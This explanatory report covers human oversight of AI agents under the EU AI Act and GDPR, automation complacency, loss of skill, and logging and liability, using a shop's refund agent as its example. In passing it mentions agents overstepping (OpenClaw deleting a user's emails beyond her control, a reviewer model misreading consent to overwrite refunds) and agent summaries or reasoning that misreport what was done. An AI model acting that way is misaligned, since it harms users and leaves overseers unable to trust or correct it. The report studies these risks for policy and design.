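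SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay loans, and a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

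By the same reasoning, if an agent recommends which customers may buy on credit and an employee nearly always agrees, the recommendation could legally count as the decision itself. The 2018 guidelines would support the same conclusion. The ruling concerned a score from a separate company, so it is less certain how far it applies within a single firm.

### Which duties apply in late 2026

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses.

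The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026 and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

A developer that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the starting date can keep selling it without meeting the duties until the developer significantly changes the design. Agents change often, and a new underlying model might well count as a significant change.

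The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's ordinary definitions cover them, and that the high-risk duties apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants probably qualifies, while one that corrects a refund formula probably doesn't.

| Rule | What it requires | Applies in December 2026? | Covers the refund agent? |
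|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Effective oversight by competent people with authority | No | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Transparency when AI interacts with people or generates content | Yes, with some transition periods | Depends on what it produces and for whom |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on significant decisions made without real human involvement | Yes | Only if it makes such decisions about people |

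For the shop, the duty closest to sign-off is therefore the one in Article 4. The 2026 amendment weakened that duty, and employers no longer have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement such as a sign-off doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because it doesn't change what the system is for. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the May 2026 draft isn't binding and the final version wouldn't be either. Under the GDPR, by contrast, real human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22, so companies have more reason to exaggerate it there.

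Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that lawmakers did not have agents in mind when they wrote the Act. They count oversight among five problems the EU still has to address.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that the whole approach is flawed because most people can't reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable. When an agency can't defend an algorithm's error rate, both it and the company that sold the algorithm can point to the official who has the final say.

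Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review that justification.

The experiments on sign-off partly support Green's first claim. People fixed 39% of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, so sign-off helped substantially. But if 10% of an agent's outputs had such defects, about 6% would still be defective after sign-off. Anyone who would reject an agent with a 6% error rate should also reject this one, however conscientious the approver. Green's argument is stronger for governments than for shops, because benefit claimants can't go elsewhere.

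Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, though the panel had given them no direct way to tell whether the valve was closed. An owner who approves "all refunds now have two decimal places" is in a similar position if the summary leaves out the rounding rule.

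### Loss of skill

A competent approver may lose that competence over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, but they still have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. Beginners could be worse off, because they may never acquire the skills they need to check an agent.

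The most direct evidence cited comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI during some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

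Other evidence is weaker. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found less connectivity between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. That may show only that they were making less effort at the time. In a survey of 666 people, Gerlich (2025) found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking critically may also be quicker to use AI.

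None of these studies followed people who supervise coding agents. If an approver's catch rate fell in the same proportion as the Polish doctors' detection rate, it would drop from 80% to about 63%. With the shop's costs, the expected loss from a wrong guess would then rise from €132 to about €210. Before the drop, an agent that is 93% sure should go ahead, because guessing costs €9.24 on average and a question costs €10. After the drop, guessing costs €14.71 on average, so the agent should ask. A designer who measured the catch rate only once would miss this change.

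Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. This explains why overseeing agents is harder, but doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, feedback on earlier work seemed to help, while experience with agents did not, so people may adapt, but only if somebody tells them what they missed.

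An approver can also fall behind without losing any skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) notes that the best system solved under 5% of the problems on the original SWE-bench in 2023, while leading systems now solve well over 90% of SWE-bench Verified. It argues that the faster systems improve, the faster their supervisors lose touch with the work.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people preserve their skill by regularly doing the task without AI, alternating between assisted and unassisted work, and writing down their own view before seeing the agent's. The shop's owner could write "three mugs should come to exactly €10.00" before opening the finished change. That takes a minute and gives the owner something to compare the code with.

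### The case for being able to intervene

Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety. It says regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. To make that possible, it wants developers to give users a trustworthy view of what the agent is doing and simple ways to redirect it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to monitor, override and stop a system, but not that they approve each action. Article 22 of the GDPR is stricter. If an agent refuses 500 loans while an employee watches a dashboard with a stop button, the employee has had no influence on most of those refusals, so they would probably still count as solely automated.

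To intervene, a person also has to notice the problem and have a working stop button and enough time to press it before the harm is done. Summer Yue noticed that OpenClaw was deleting her emails but couldn't stop it from her phone. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. In the clock experiments, attention dropped steeply after 30 minutes. The median stretch in Claude Code is only about 45 seconds, though.

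Anthropic qualifies the argument somewhat, noting that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, make the same point about law, where only a qualified practitioner can verify the work. They also warn that when many agents interact, the demand for oversight can outgrow people's capacity to intervene.

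Anthropic's data on agents built by other companies suggest that people are less involved when the work is harder to check. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, but only 67% of those on complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none.

### What would settle the disagreement

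Neither side thinks a person's presence is enough or wants people to approve every small step. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, clear limits on what an agent may do alone, and reviews of whole batches of work. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people who step back from the work can still intervene.

If Anthropic is right, replacing routine approvals with monitoring shouldn't increase harm, as long as the monitoring works. The experiment with 1,053 testers and the comparison of flagged sessions are consistent with this, but in both, a classifier had replaced the person, so they provide little evidence of how well people monitor.

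If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the same person should catch fewer errors after months of supervising agents, even when the errors are no harder to catch and the person is well rested. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often doesn't test this prediction, but the greater success of advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* shows why a loss of skill would matter.

An employer could test both predictions by randomly assigning developers to approve each action, to monitor the agent and intervene, or to do part of their work without an agent. The employer could plant errors at the start and six months later to see whose catch rate had fallen, and set a task without AI to see whether skill had also fallen. If the first two groups declined equally and the third did not, practice would matter more than the style of supervision.

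### Who answers for an output

When software has done most of the checks, several people and companies may have had a chance to prevent an error. A customer who gets the wrong refund doesn't need to work out who missed the error, because the shop owes the correct amount whichever check failed. The AI Act similarly gives duties to both the provider that develops a system and the company that uses it. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that a company that builds an agent on somebody else's compliant model can still have duties of its own.

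*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also lists the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that apply. The directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence, for example for injury or the loss of private data. The directive doesn't cover a shop's business losses, so the owner would have to rely on the contract with the agent's supplier.

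Inside a company, a fair way to avoid Elish's crumple zone is to hold people responsible for what they could have prevented. For the shop, that might work as follows:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Record that would show this |
|---|---|---|
| The review package stated the wrong rounding rule and the owner approved it | The owner | A copy of what the owner saw |
| The package left the rule out | Whoever designed the package, and the agent's supplier | The same copy, next to the code |
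| The reviewer model mistook a remark for consent to overwrite old refunds | The reviewer's supplier, and whoever gave the agent access to live data | The remark, the command, the verdict and its reason |
| A broad rule let a harmful command run without review | Whoever wrote the rule | The rule, its author and its date |

Without such records, the owner's approval may be the only clear event in the history, and the blame will tend to go there.

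AAIF uses a refund to illustrate what a company may have to reconstruct: which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. Naming someone with the authority to stop the payment is not enough, because that person also needs an opportunity to do so. An owner has no such opportunity if the agent finishes at 3 a.m. and the payment goes out at 3:01.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a contribution to a Commission discussion forum, argues that companies should be able to prove oversight of each action an agent takes, because a model that passed every test before release can still cause harm through a series of harmless-looking steps. This needn't require a person to approve each action. The harness can record every command and the check that allowed it, and a person can examine the record if something goes wrong.

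The harness should write this log, in a place the agent can't edit. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw record of its actions. They also cite evidence that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. A good log can therefore show that the agent rounded down and which instructions it had at the time, but perhaps not why it chose that rule. The log should also keep the full conversation, including anything the agent later dropped to save space. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether the agent ignored an instruction or no longer had it.

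Langer, Lazar and Baum list record keeping among the AI Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Once those rules apply, companies that use such systems will have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. An annual audit might not find a wrong rounding rule within six months, so the shop would do better to keep its records until the year's accounts are closed. The logs will also contain customers' details, which the shop can't keep longer than it needs them under the GDPR. Recording order numbers instead of names would reduce that problem.
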